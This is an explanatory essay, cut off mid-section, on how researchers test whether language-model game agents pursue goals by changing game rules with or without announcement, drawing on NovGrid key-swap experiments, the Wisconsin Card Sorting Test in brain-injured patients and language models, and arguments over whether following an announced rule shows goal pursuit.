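# Announced and unannounced rule changes in tests of language-model game agents

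## Why game rules are changed to test for goals

In a rule-change test, researchers let an agent play a game until it can win, then change how the game responds to its moves while keeping the objective the same. If the agent still reaches the objective, they have some evidence that it was pursuing that objective all along and had not just learned a sequence of moves that used to work. Many of the agents now being tested are language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers can tell these agents about the change, which they could not do with earlier game-playing programs.

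An agent pursues a goal when it chooses actions because it expects them to bring about some outcome, and chooses others when that expectation changes. A routine is a fixed way of acting that happens to produce the outcome. An observer cannot tell the two apart while the game stays the same. If a rule change blocks the usual route, an agent with a goal should look for another, while an agent with only a routine should continue as before.

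In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James distinguished minds from mechanisms by whether they find another way to the same end when their path is blocked. Iron filings fly towards a magnet, but if a card covers the magnet, they press against the card and never move around its edge. Romeo also moves straight towards Juliet when nothing is in the way, but if a wall separates them, he climbs it. James wrote that with the lover "it is the end which is fixed, the path may be modified ...".

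James also reported cases that complicate the test. Physiologists had put acid on the right knee of a headless frog, which wiped it off with its right foot. When they amputated that foot, the frog often used the left one, though sometimes it just moved the stump through the air. Another physiologist, Goltz, trapped frogs without cerebral hemispheres under a glass bell in water, and they often swam down and out under the rim. Either a headless frog pursues ends, or a mechanism without ends can still find a second route. James declined to judge what the frogs proved, but he kept the criterion.

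Success after a rule change is evidence of goal pursuit only to the extent that it would have been unlikely without goal pursuit. The ratio P(success | goal pursuit) / P(success | rival explanation) measures the strength of that evidence. A tester who compares goal pursuit only with the simplest rival, a fixed routine, will overstate the evidence. Failure is also ambiguous. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that an agent may fail consistently because it lacks the ability, whatever its goals.

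### The yellow key and the blue key

*NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) modifies MiniGrid, a simulator of small rooms made of squares, so that its rules can change partway through. In one task, the agent has to get through a locked door to reach a green square, and it learns to fetch the yellow key that opens the door. In a change called DoorKeyChange, the yellow key then stops working and only the blue key opens the door, but the goal is still the green square.

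When the yellow key no longer opens the door, an agent that only follows a routine keeps trying it, while an agent trying to reach the green square switches to the blue key. The second agent is replanning, which means working out a new course of action towards the same goal after the old one has stopped working.

Some rule changes in NovGrid make the shortest solution longer, such as requiring two keys for a door instead of one, and others make it shorter, such as letting the agent open a door without a key. Swapping the keys doesn't change the length, so a failure can't be explained by the game having become harder. The swap also doesn't change the reward for reaching the goal or the actions the agent can take.

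A rule change alters how the game responds to actions but leaves the objective the same. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026), which deals with agents on command-line tasks instead of games, adds a useful condition. The change has to break an assumption that a successful run relied on while leaving the task solvable, so repainting the walls of a room would not count.

### Agents that could not read

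Tests of this kind came out of research on reinforcement learning, in which a program plays a game repeatedly and a training algorithm adjusts it to make actions that led to reward more likely. In February 2019 DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced SAIL-ON, a programme to build systems that could cope with novelty. It later helped to fund NovGrid. "Imagine if the rules for chess were changed mid-game," said the programme's manager, Ted Senator, in DARPA's *Teaching AI Systems to Adapt to Dynamic Environments* (2019).

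Senator's chess examples mixed two kinds of change. Enlarging the board or letting rooks move like bishops changes the rules but keeps checkmate as the aim. The aim itself changes if a player wins by capturing all the pawns. An agent that kept pursuing the king would lose that game, but its persistence would be rather good evidence that it had a goal. Balloch and colleagues deliberately excluded changes of aim from NovGrid.

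SAIL-ON ran until 2023. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) describes its main precaution, a firewall between the ten teams that built agents and the six other teams that evaluated them. The teams were separated because in earlier work the same people had often done both jobs and were unlikely to be surprised by their own tests.

Keeping the changes secret from the agents took no such effort, because the agents could not understand language. *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games* (Peng, Balloch and Riedl, 2021) compared rule changes to the "house rules" that groups of friends bring to Monopoly, which rarely trouble people who know the game but can ruin a reinforcement-learning agent's performance. The comparison is a little unfair to the agent, since people usually have a house rule explained to them before they play, and the agents in these experiments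 were told nothing. A tester could have added a warning light to the screen, but the agent would have needed training to learn what the light meant. Every change was therefore unannounced, and the agent could learn of it only by encountering it during play.

At the time, agents usually needed more training to adapt. In the 2022 experiment, Balloch and colleagues used a standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), to train a neural network on a 6-by-6 grid with two keys. Training lasted 500,000 steps, or a little under 2,000 episodes (runs of the game from the starting position to success or a time limit). Then the keys swapped roles. Without further training, the network's reward was about 0.05, compared with zero for an agent moving at random. With further training, its reward levelled off after around 300,000 more steps at 0.8, which was lower than before the swap.

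Balloch's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, repeated the swap on a larger scale. The agent trains with the yellow key long enough for most runs to master that version of the game. At step 5,000,000, without warning, the blue key starts to work instead. Training continues, and Balloch counts the steps until the agent reaches 95 per cent of its best performance in the changed game. Plain PPO needed about 1.5 million steps on average. The fastest variant, which adds random noise to the network's weights to make the agent try more things, needed a little under a million. Both averages exclude the runs that never recovered.

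It is hard to call this replanning, because the networks learned the yellow-key habit through millions of steps of trial and reward, and replaced it with a blue-key habit through more of the same training. By James's criterion, they look more like the filings than like Romeo. DARPA reached roughly the same conclusion about the machines of 2019, which "continue to apply outmoded techniques until they are retrained".

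There were exceptions. Peng and colleagues designed an agent that keeps an explicit graph of the game's rules, updates it when play contradicts it, and then practices in imaginary games under the new rules. Holder and colleagues found that some agents did well after a change without adapting, because their method never depended on the detail that had changed. For example, an agent that always tries every key on every door would pass the key swap, but this would not show that it had replanned.

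### What a prompt adds

A language-model agent is a language model that acts in an environment over many steps, reading observations and choosing actions. The model only takes in and puts out text, so it needs software, called a harness, to supply its prompt and tools, carry out the actions it chooses and keep a record of past steps.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a very simple harness. A standing instruction tells the model that it is an agent in an interactive environment, that it may reason step by step and that it must name one action per output. Another message describes the task and the starting state. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) uses a more elaborate harness. A fixed prompt explains the rules and the reply format, and at every step the harness writes a new message containing the agent's 11-by-11 view of the map, its available actions, its recent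 steps and its own notes. The prompt and messages leave out one rule, which the agent has to work out over five attempts on the same map.

Whoever writes those prompts decides whether to tell the agent about the blue key, a choice that did not arise with PPO.

A language model has also learned a lot about games before the test begins. Arghal and colleagues put GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, into a grid with a key and a locked door, and explained both in the prompt. The model reached the goal in all 100 runs. When they removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. Three quarters of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. They guess that the model had absorbed the link between keys and progress in games, and that the goal in the prompt did not always override it. A language model may therefore fetch a key because players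 usually do, and not because it needs the key to reach the goal.

*Learn2Play Bench* (2026) deliberately uses games with hidden rules that conflict with common game knowledge. *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) also does this in a test very similar to the key swap, but with three keys, where the key that matches the door's colour is a decoy. For the first 20 episodes, only the blue key opens the red door. From episode 21, only the green key does, and nobody tells the agent.

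The results show how far the field has moved since PPO. Wang and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, with its weights frozen. They built a system around it that writes down hypotheses about how the world responds, tests them by experiment and withdraws them when the evidence contradicts them. In the mildest version of the game, this agent solved 83 per cent of episodes before the switch and 78 per cent in the 20 episodes after it. In a harder version, where the agent can lift the target box only with the door shut and its hands empty, success rose from 62 to 95 per cent. The 2022 network needed the equivalent of about 1,200 episodes, measured at its average episode length before the swap, to settle down afterwards.

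In the mildest version of the same experiment, a control agent using the same model without any learned rules solved 48 per cent of episodes before the switch and 50 per cent after. The steady score probably doesn't show adaptation, because this agent carried no lessons from one episode to the next and so had no blue-key habit for the switch to break. For agents that do have a memory, *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) warns that stored summaries become unreliable when the agent retrieves them without taking account of a rule change. Because the harness affects the result in both cases, any conclusion about goals applies to the model and its harness together.

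A language model can also change its behavior within a single episode, without learning from earlier ones. In *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning*, Guo, Ju and colleagues (2026) separate two sources of skill at games: computation during play, such as reasoning from the rules and searching over possible moves, and experience built up over many games. The PPO networks had to get nearly all their skill from experience. A language model can reason from what it has just read, so if its prompt includes the rule that only the blue key works, it can apply that rule on its first move.

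The tester may say nothing about a rule change, warn that something may change, or state the exact new rule. Suppose the blue key now opens the door instead of the yellow one, and the agent opens the door with it. If the prompt described the new rule, the agent may have been trying to reach the green square, or it may simply have done what the prompt suggested. If nobody mentioned the change and the agent went straight to the blue key, the most likely explanations are that it got lucky, that information about the change leaked, or that it never had a yellow-key routine. If it tried the yellow key, noticed that the door stayed shut and then fetched the blue one, it may have replanned, or it may just have a habit of trying the next key when one fails. The agent opens the door in every case, so how much this shows about its goal depends on whether it was told of the change, was not told, or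 found out by playing.

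## How much an agent can be told about a change

Researchers usually divide rule changes into announced and unannounced ones, but announcements vary in how much information they contain. A change would count as announced whether the tester only warned that the rules might change, leaving the agent to work out nearly everything, or explained which key to fetch, leaving it almost nothing to work out.

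### From silence to instructions

In the key-and-door game, the tester can add a line to the prompt about the key swap. The table gives an example for each level of disclosure.

| Level | Line in the prompt | What the agent still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | That rules can change at all, whether they have, what the new rule is, and what to do |
| Warning | "The rules of this game may change while you play." | Whether they have changed yet, what the new rule is, and what to do |
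| Alert | "The rules of this game have just changed." | What the new rule is, and what to do |
| New rule | "The yellow key no longer opens the door. The blue key opens it now." | What to do |
| Instruction | "Pick up the blue key and use it on the door." | Only how to carry out the steps |

When the yellow key fails, an agent that has had only a warning can't be sure that the rules have changed, because it may have made a mistake, such as facing the wrong way when it used the key. An alert removes most of that doubt. A warning can also affect play before the rules change. The agent might start trying the blue key while the yellow one still works, so a tester who uses warnings should also include them in some games where the rules stay the same.

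An agent that is told the new rule still has to plan a route to the blue key, while one that is told what to do can follow the instruction without planning the route or knowing why the key matters.

Testers can also give advice without revealing the new rule. "If a key doesn't work, try another one" contains no information about the blue key, but it gives the agent a simple policy called win-stay, lose-shift, in which it repeats what worked and tries something else after a failure. If the agent then opens the door, it may just have been following this policy.

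### The list of possible rules

The tester can also tell the agent which rules are possible, regardless of how much they disclose about the change itself. For example, they could add the line "Exactly one key opens the door, either the yellow one or the blue one" to the prompt. If the yellow key then fails, the agent can go straight to the blue key. Without that line, the agent has to consider that the lock has jammed, that the door now needs both keys, or that a switch elsewhere controls it.

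This matters when the agent has been told nothing or has received only a warning or an alert, but not once it has the new rule or an instruction. There are therefore eight conditions to choose from, rather than just two, "announced" and "unannounced".

In a simple case, an alert prevents exactly one error per change. Suppose the agent knows that one of *n* rules is in force, that a change always brings in a different rule, and that each attempt tests one rule. Without an alert, the agent makes one error before it learns that the old rule no longer applies. It then has *n* − 1 candidates left, and if it tries them in random order it makes (*n* − 2)/2 further errors on average, for a total of *n*/2 per change. With an alert, the agent avoids the first error, so the average drops to *n*/2 − 1.

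With two keys, the agent makes one error without an alert and none with it. An alert and a list of the two possible rules therefore give the agent as much information as stating the new rule, even though the tester never mentions the blue key.

### The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test

Psychologists have varied both kinds of disclosure in card experiments on people. The most common test of this kind is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which Grant and Berg devised in 1948 to study abstract reasoning and how people respond to changing conditions (Nyhus and Barceló, 2009).

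The player matches each card from a pack of 128 to one of four key cards. The cards have symbols that vary in colour, shape and number. A card with two red triangles could go with the red card, the triangle card or the card with two symbols, but only one attribute counts at any time. The examiner tells the player only whether each match is right. After ten correct matches in a row, the examiner switches to another attribute without warning. The test ends after six such streaks or when the pack runs out.

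As in the key swap, the aim stays the same, but each match takes a single move, so the player has no route to replan. The test covers noticing a change and finding the new rule, but not the planning that follows in a game.

Some players keep sorting by colour, which was right under the old rule, long after the examiner has started to call it wrong. Psychologists call this perseveration. In 1963 Brenda Milner reported that patients with damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an outer part of the frontal lobes, made more of these errors than patients with damage elsewhere. The test became a standard measure of frontal damage, although Nyhus and Barceló list many later studies in which patients with damage to other areas also did badly.

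The usual scoring is slightly unfair to the player because it counts any wrong match that fits the old rule as a perseverative error, including the first one after a switch, before the player has had any feedback on the new rule. Even a perfect player would usually make one such error per switch.

### Telling patients more

In *Wisconsin Card Sorting Test performance in patients*, Stuss, Levine and colleagues (2000) gave the same people the test repeatedly, with more information each time. They recruited 16 healthy controls and 46 patients, each with a single area of brain damage from causes such as strokes, tumours and injuries. The damage was frontal in 35 patients and elsewhere in 11.

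Everyone first sorted 128 cards under the standard instructions. The examiner then explained that the cards could be sorted by colour, shape or number, and everyone sorted 64 more. Only the patients sorted a final 64 cards. The examiner repeated the three rules to them and asked them to begin with colour. After each run of ten correct sorts, the examiner announced, "Now I'm changing how you sort beginning with the next card." The patients still had to find out which rule came next. In the terms used above, they started with nothing, then got the list of rules, and finally the list and an alert.

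The 25 patients with damage to the left or right dorsolateral area, or to the upper part of the frontal lobes' inner surface, completed fewer rules on the standard test than the controls and perseverated more. Nine of the frontal patients never completed the first rule.

Naming the three rules did little to narrow the gap. These patients still completed fewer rules and perseverated more than the controls and the patients with damage elsewhere. Many patients had already named the rules aloud during the standard test, so the examiner was telling them something they knew.

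The alert had a much larger effect. The same three groups completed more than twice as many rules as they had with the previous 64 cards, and they made fewer perseverative errors. They still did worse than the other patients, though the difference was not significant on every measure.

The information in the alert can't fully explain this improvement. By the arithmetic above, an alert saves a perfect player one error per switch. Over 64 cards, that player would complete about six rules instead of about five. The patients more than doubled their totals, so the alert probably helped them stop using the old rule as well as informing them that it no longer applied.

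Stuss and colleagues concluded that the main problem for most frontal patients was "not the lack of knowledge but the use of knowledge". They contrasted this with an earlier study of people with schizophrenia, in which 62 per cent of those who had done poorly improved when the experimenters stated the rules. Disclosure can therefore help diagnose a failure, because if a player still fails after learning the possible rules, ignorance of them was probably not the main cause.

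More information seems to have made performance worse for ten patients with damage confined to the lower part of the frontal lobes' inner surface. They did about as well as the controls on the standard test. Once they knew the three rules, they more often made an error after at least three correct sorts in a row, averaging 1.7 such errors over the first 128 cards and 2.6 over the next 64. They didn't perseverate more, and these errors almost disappeared when the examiner began to announce the switches.

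Stuss and colleagues suggest that the extra information made these patients think about something they had been doing automatically. They had seen a similar effect in lobotomy patients in 1983. But the evidence is fairly weak. The ten patients lost track significantly more often than the controls, but the comparison across all the groups fell just short of significance, and more than half the controls also lost track at least once.

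Stuss and colleagues also concluded that announcing the switches makes the test less sensitive to frontal damage, because people who would otherwise fail start to succeed. They applied this conclusion to the modified card-sorting test that Nelson introduced in 1976 as well, in which the examiner announces each switch.

The studies that Nyhus and Barceló review don't settle how much an announcement reduces the test's sensitivity. Nelson compared 25 patients with frontal tumours to 28 with tumours elsewhere, and the frontal group still completed fewer rules and perseverated more. In 1993 van den Broek and colleagues used a modified version and found no difference between frontal and non-frontal damage, but so did some studies that used the standard test.

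An announcement can weaken a test for goal pursuit in the same way, by making success likely even for agents without a goal.

The doubling in the final round can't be attributed to the alerts alone. All the patients completed the conditions in the same order, so they had already sorted 192 cards when the announcements began, and practice may account for part of the improvement. The examiner also told them the first rule in that round, which would have helped the patients who had never found one. The controls skipped the round because they had already reached the ceiling in the previous one, so nobody knows how much healthy people would have gained. Assigning different patients to each condition, or varying the order, would have separated these effects.

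### Language models sort cards

Three recent studies gave the card-sorting test to language models, and their main texts suggest that each disclosed a different amount about the rule change. In *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) write that they told the models in the instructions that the rule would change. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write that participants knew the rule could change but not when or how. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) describe a rule that changes "without expressly informing the participant".

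The prompts printed in the appendices don't match these descriptions very well, so comparing the three sets of results doesn't reliably show the effect of disclosure.

De Langis and colleagues combined three versions of their instructions with ten text layouts to make 30 prompts. Only one version mentions that the rule may change, so 20 of the prompts contain no warning. Haznitrama and colleagues told the models that an error means either a mistake or a changed rule, and told their human participants that the rule changes periodically, although their description sounds the most secretive. They gave no alert when the rule changed. "Without notice" can therefore mean no advance warning or no alert at the moment of the change, and a reader needs to see the prompt to know which.

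| | de Langis and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Haznitrama and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning of a change | In one of three versions | Yes | Yes |
| Alert at each change | No | No | No |
| Possible rules | An example of each | Listed | Listed |
| Advice | Try another rule after an error | Adjust the rule after an error | Keep a rule until it fails, then correct the mistake or find the new rule |
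| When the rule changes | After 10 to 15 cards, whatever the score | After 8 correct matches in a row | After 5 correct matches in a row |
| Reasoning before each answer | None | A brief reason | Step by step |
| Main score | Share of correct matches | Number of correct matches in 64 rounds | How quickly the model completes each rule |

All three prompts also contain advice. Li and colleagues calculate that the best strategy in their version is win-stay, lose-shift, which means keeping the current attribute after a correct match and switching after an incorrect one. Their prompt includes the part about switching, and the prompt from Haznitrama and colleagues includes both parts. A model that does well in these tests may be following the strategy in its prompt, so its score is weak evidence that it would have found that strategy on its own while pursuing a goal.

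Models' results range from near chance to better than people's. De Langis and colleagues tested six open 2024 models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 families on 102 cards per prompt. The models matched 27 to 44 per cent of the cards correctly, against an estimated 77 per cent for people. Always sorting by the same attribute would have matched about a third. The models didn't improve as they saw more cards under a new rule, and their accuracy fell as the conversation went on.

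The prompt may have contributed to these scores. In the original version, the example meant to show sorting by number matches two yellow triangles with four green triangles, which is a match by shape. If the models received the example as printed, they started with wrong information about one of the three rules.

The models also had to answer immediately, which is a more important factor. The researchers required this because the human test is meant to measure quick, automatic responses. *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility*, by Hao, Alexandre and Yu (2025), shows how much this can matter. In that study, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched 64 cards described in text, and the rule changed after ten correct matches in a row. The models completed an average of 0.3 to 0.5 rules when they answered directly and 4.6 to 5.0 when they reasoned step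 by step. Thirty healthy people averaged 4.7. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed five rules in every run when it reasoned step by step, about as many as a perfect player would complete without being told about the changes.

Hao and colleagues also checked whether the models were relying on familiarity with a famous test. They kept the logic of the test but replaced the cards with alien planetary systems that differed in orbit, atmosphere and number of moons. The models again struggled when they answered directly and did well when they reasoned.

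Li and colleagues let their models give a brief reason before each choice, and these models did much better than the models that had to answer immediately. They compared GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 with 120 people. DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as the people, and the other four did significantly better. Those four made more perseverative errors than other errors, while the people showed the opposite pattern.

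That is what good play looks like under this scoring, not a sign of rigidity in the models. With three possible rules and no alert, a perfect player averages one perseverative error and half an error of another kind per switch. The people made more of the other errors because they made more random mistakes.

Haznitrama and colleagues tested ten newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. For each rule, a model's score is five divided by the number of cards it needed to get five correct matches in a row, or zero if it never did. A model that makes one error before finding the new rule gets 5/6, or 0.83, so a score near 0.83 is close to perfect. On the easier text version, with three possible rules, eight of the ten models scored between 0.76 and 0.85. Eleven people averaged 0.82, or 0.86 when they could see their previous moves, as the models could.

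The other two models did much worse. Qwen3-VL-235B scored 0.23, and in 73 per cent of the turns where feedback had already ruled out at least one rule, it chose a rule that had been ruled out. GPT-5 never did this. These rates count only rules eliminated since the last switch, so they exclude the unavoidable first error. They can't be compared directly with the perseverative errors in the other studies.

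All of these models have since been superseded, and the low scores from 2024 are weak evidence of what current models can do. Comparing the scores also doesn't isolate the effect of disclosure, even for the older models, because the studies differ in too many other ways. Scores can change even when the disclosure doesn't. Grok 4.1 Fast fell from 0.84 to 0.11 when Haznitrama and colleagues showed the cards as pictures instead of text, with the same three rules and the same warning.

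## Whether adapting to an announced change shows more than reading

If an agent fetches the blue key after reading that it now opens the door, a sceptic can say that any good reader would have done the same. The sceptic's argument has four steps:

1. The announcement and the rest of the prompt contain everything the agent needs to work out the new best action.
2. A system that turns text into fitting actions can do this without a standing goal, meaning one it holds independently of the text in front of it.
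3. Such a system would therefore succeed about as often as an agent with a goal.
4. So success after an announced change is no evidence of goal pursuit.

An announced change can rule out a fixed routine even if it can't distinguish an agent with a goal from a good reader without one. Suppose that after the announcement, an agent with a goal succeeds in 95 per cent of games, a good reader without a goal also succeeds in 95 per cent, and an agent with a fixed yellow-key routine succeeds in 5 per cent. Success then favours a goal over the routine by 19 to 1, but doesn't favour a goal over reading.

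### How much the text contains

The first premise is true of an instruction such as "Pick up the blue key." Whether it is true of a statement of the new rule depends on what "contain" means. The rules of chess fit on a few pages and in principle determine the best move in every position, but nobody can find that move just by reading them. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about game environments in general, that knowing how an environment works helps with planning but doesn't directly specify how to act.

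In small games, though, strong models now get from the rules to a good policy quite easily. Zhang and colleagues gave OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running on GPT-6 Astra, the source code of several environments, including MiniGrid, and the agent wrote programs to play in them. These programs matched or beat networks trained by reinforcement learning, with far less experience, and in some tasks the agent needed no trial and error. The code includes the reward function, so the agent could read what to aim for as well as how the game works. The finished program is a fixed routine that plays without any language model, so if there was any goal pursuit, it happened while the agent was writing the program.

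Models can also work out what a text only implies. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, gave 11 open models pairs of statements such as "Alice has daughter Beth" and "Beth has daughter Carol", then asked how Alice and Carol were related. Models with more than about ten billion parameters usually answered correctly. They did just as well when random three-letter strings replaced the names, so they weren't relying on what they knew about particular people. The task involves no game and no outcome to bring about. This helps the sceptic, because it means that drawing a conclusion from two sentences doesn't require a goal of the relevant kind.

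Stating a fact can remove most of the difficulty of a problem. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) compares two versions of the same programming questions, one that reveals a hidden variable and one that requires the model to infer it. Reasoning models such as o4-mini answered nearly all the questions correctly when the variable was revealed, but less than half when they had to infer it. An announcement about the blue key similarly helps a player by stating what it would otherwise have to infer.

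The first premise is therefore close to true for a strong model on a small grid. It becomes less true as working out the right action from the rule takes more steps.

### Facts and instructions

The main objection to the argument concerns its second premise. An agent can obey the instruction "Take the blue key" without caring about the door. But "The blue key now opens the door" is a fact. It gives an agent that wants the door open a reason to fetch the key, and an agent that wants it shut a reason to hide the key. An agent with no interest in the door has no reason to act on the fact. So if the fact changes what an agent does, and in the right direction, the agent seems to want something.

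The sceptic can answer that the prompt usually states the objective too. The instruction "Reach the green square", the line about the blue key and a map of the grid together imply what to do next, so the agent doesn't have to want anything beyond producing actions that fit the text.

A tester can at least find out whether the agent combines these lines by varying the objective and keeping the announcement the same. Suppose there is also a red square on the near side of the door. Half the agents have to reach the green square and half the red one, and all of them read that the blue key now opens the door. An agent that treats the announcement as an instruction will fetch the key in both cases, while one that treats it as a fact will fetch the key only when it has to get through the door. If the agents fetch the key only when they need it, the sceptic has to accept that their actions depend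 on both their objective and what they have read about the keys. The sceptic can still argue that following a stated objective through several inferred steps differs from pursuing a goal.

One view is that an agent can have a goal that someone else gave it. A courier who delivers a parcel because a dispatcher asked her to has that goal while she is delivering it, and if a street is closed she will take another. The source of the goal doesn't affect how she finds her way. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* is consistent with this view in practice, since it measures how far models use their abilities towards a goal that the tester gives them.

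Some evidence from inside a model supports this answer. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct as it wrote programs with several sub-tasks, such as checking a list of words for palindromes. They found 122 attention heads, the components that fetch information from earlier text, whose output represents the next sub-task. They could usually get a correct description of the sub-task from that output a few tokens before the model began to write it. When they copied the output from a Python program into a C++ one, the model usually wrote different code that carried out the same operation in C++. The representation therefore specifies the operation without fixing the code, which is much of what people mean by a goal.

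The same experiments also suggest that the model has no standing goal in the sceptic's sense. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, can't carry an internal state forward over a long stretch of text. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model instead keeps re-reading the task description, compares it with what it has written so far and works on what is missing. When they changed what the model's attention heads read from the description halfway through a sub-task, they could redirect the model to a different sub-task. They still call this repeated checking goal-seeking. On their account, the sceptic's second premise is literally correct, but an agent without a standing goal may still pursue a goal by looking it up at every step.

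The other answer is that the difference matters. The courier still knows where she is going if the dispatcher's note blows away, but an agent that depends on re-reading its objective would lose it along with the text. Such an agent would also have pursued any other objective just as readily. Sen Sharma and colleagues also report that models of the size they studied don't reliably persist when they meet an unexpected obstacle. James saw that persistence in Romeo but not in the iron filings, so representing the next sub-task isn't enough to pass his test.

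The better answer depends on what the tester wants to predict. Knowing that an agent plans towards the objective in its prompt is enough to predict what it will do with a given prompt. But predicting what it will do when nobody has stated an objective requires knowing about any standing goals it has, and a test that states both the objective and the new rule can't reveal those. Announcing the change mid-game wouldn't help, because most harnesses keep the objective in the prompt throughout.

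### Announcements that leave more to plan

A tester can still make reading alone less sufficient by choosing changes whose consequences the announcement doesn't spell out. Suppose the usual route to the green square passes through two yellow doors. One yellow key opens both, and a long corridor bypasses the first. The grid also contains a blue key, an empty cupboard and a strip of lava across the most direct way to the green square.

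The table compares a planner with a reader of instructions, who does whatever a line suggests and otherwise carries on as before.

| Announcement | Reader of instructions | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| "A key now breaks once it has opened a door." | Uses the key on the first door and gets stuck at the second | Takes the corridor and saves the key for the second door |
| "The blue key now opens the cupboard." | Fetches the blue key and opens the cupboard | Ignores both and takes the usual route |
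| "Lava is now harmless." | Walks round the lava as before | Crosses the lava |

The breaking key is the hardest of these changes, because the agent has to consider the second door before it uses the key on the first. The agent also can't undo a mistake, so one that tries one thing after another won't get through.

Models find stated changes harder to follow when the answer takes more steps to work out. In *The Table Says Otherwise*, Wang and Liu (2026) altered facts in a football database, such as which country a club plays in, and asked models the same questions about the original and altered versions. GPT-5.4-Mini was equally accurate on both when it only had to read one cell. Its accuracy was 10 points lower on the altered version when it had to combine tables, and 19 points lower when it also had to put events in order or compare them. In many of the changed answers that Wang and Liu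 inspected, the models had started to justify their answers with real-world facts that the tables contradicted.

The prompt didn't ask for step-by-step reasoning, which might have narrowed the gap. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite lost only about 5 points on the hardest questions. But larger models have this problem too. In *The Illusion of What If* (2026), which asks open-ended questions about imagined worlds, GPT-5.5 drifted from the stated premise in 14.5 per cent of cases and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 35.5 per cent.

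The cupboard case tests whether the agent can ignore an announcement. Arghal and colleagues ran a similar experiment, in which two equally short routes led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them. Their model picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs. This took no extra steps, so it hardly counts as a mistake, but a planner that ignored the key would have chosen that route only about half the time. The prompt's explanation of keys and doors may have made the key look important.

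The lava change is different because an agent that misses the shortcut still reaches the green square. The success rate will look the same, so the tester has to compare route lengths. Keeping to the old route is also weak evidence that the agent has no goal. The agent may accept any route that works, or it may prefer not to risk losing the game by relying on one sentence about lava.

Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023) used announcements of this kind in the text puzzles of *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and planning in Large Language Models with CogEval*. In one, room 1 leads through room 3 to a chest with 10 dollars in room 5, and room 2 leads through room 4 to a chest with 50 dollars in room 6. The model is then told that the door in room 3 suddenly leads to room 6 and the door in room 4 to room 5, and is asked which room to choose from the lobby. The prompt does not mention that room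 1 is now the better choice. Another prompt adds a door that shortens the route to the 50 dollars.

GPT-4 scored 0.99 out of 1 when the target was one step away, 0.60 when doors had changed and 0.56 when there was a new shortcut. It scored 1.00 on shortcut prompts that also encouraged it to reason step by step. Momennejad and colleagues concluded that the models of the time had little ability to plan from a map. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a model that can write a working MiniGrid policy from source code would probably navigate the six rooms easily.

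An agent that passes all three versions on the grid has done more than obey, because it has worked out consequences, ignored a line that didn't help and found an improvement that nobody suggested. The sceptic's "system that turns text into fitting actions" must then contain a planner, so calling it a reader is no longer much of an alternative explanation. The sceptic can still deny that the agent has a goal of its own.

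### Knowing the rule and playing against it

The third premise holds only if a good reader acts on what it has read. In experiments with altered rules, models often don't, even when they have clearly understood the announcement.

In an early example, *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 and three other models on familiar and altered versions of 11 kinds of task, with the alteration stated in the prompt. The models had to add in base 9 instead of base 10, for example, or judge whether a chess opening was legal when the knights and bishops had swapped starting squares. They usually did better than chance on the altered versions but much worse than on the familiar ones. In arithmetic, some scores fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero.

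Wu and colleagues checked separately whether the models had understood the rule change, for example by asking where the knights and bishops now stood. GPT-4 usually passed these checks and still did worse on the task, so it hadn't simply overlooked the announcement. Models were also better at addition in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, even though 9 and 11 are closer to base 10. This suggests they relied on practice as well as on the rule they had just read. Including up to 16 worked examples in the prompt narrowed the gap for GPT-4 but didn't close it.

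Newer models show a similar pattern, and the wording of the rule matters a great deal. In *Beyond Perception Errors*, Alam (2026) showed finished games of tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, Reversi and Dots and Boxes to 14 models and asked who had won, under either the usual rule or its reverse. GPT-5.2 was right 88 per cent of the time under the usual rules and 76 per cent under the reversed ones. The averages across all the models were 67 and 53 per cent.

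Alam then replaced "winner" and "loser" with two meaningless tags, KAP and POM. The average gap shrank from 14.6 points to 2.3. When the prompt explained that KAP was the favourable outcome, the gap grew back to nearly 13 points. The boards and rules hadn't changed, so most of the difficulty seems to have come from the associations of winning and losing. Reversing who wins changes the objective, and the models don't choose any moves, so the experiment isn't strictly a rule-change test. Still, it is a good reason to try an announcement in several wordings before drawing conclusions from a failure.

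In *Unpropagated Refutation in Atomic Chess* (2026), Co and Konuganti tested models that did have to choose moves. Atomic chess uses the ordinary board, pieces and notation, but every capture causes an explosion that also removes the capturing piece and nearby pieces. Taking a rook with the queen, often an excellent move in ordinary chess, therefore always loses the queen.

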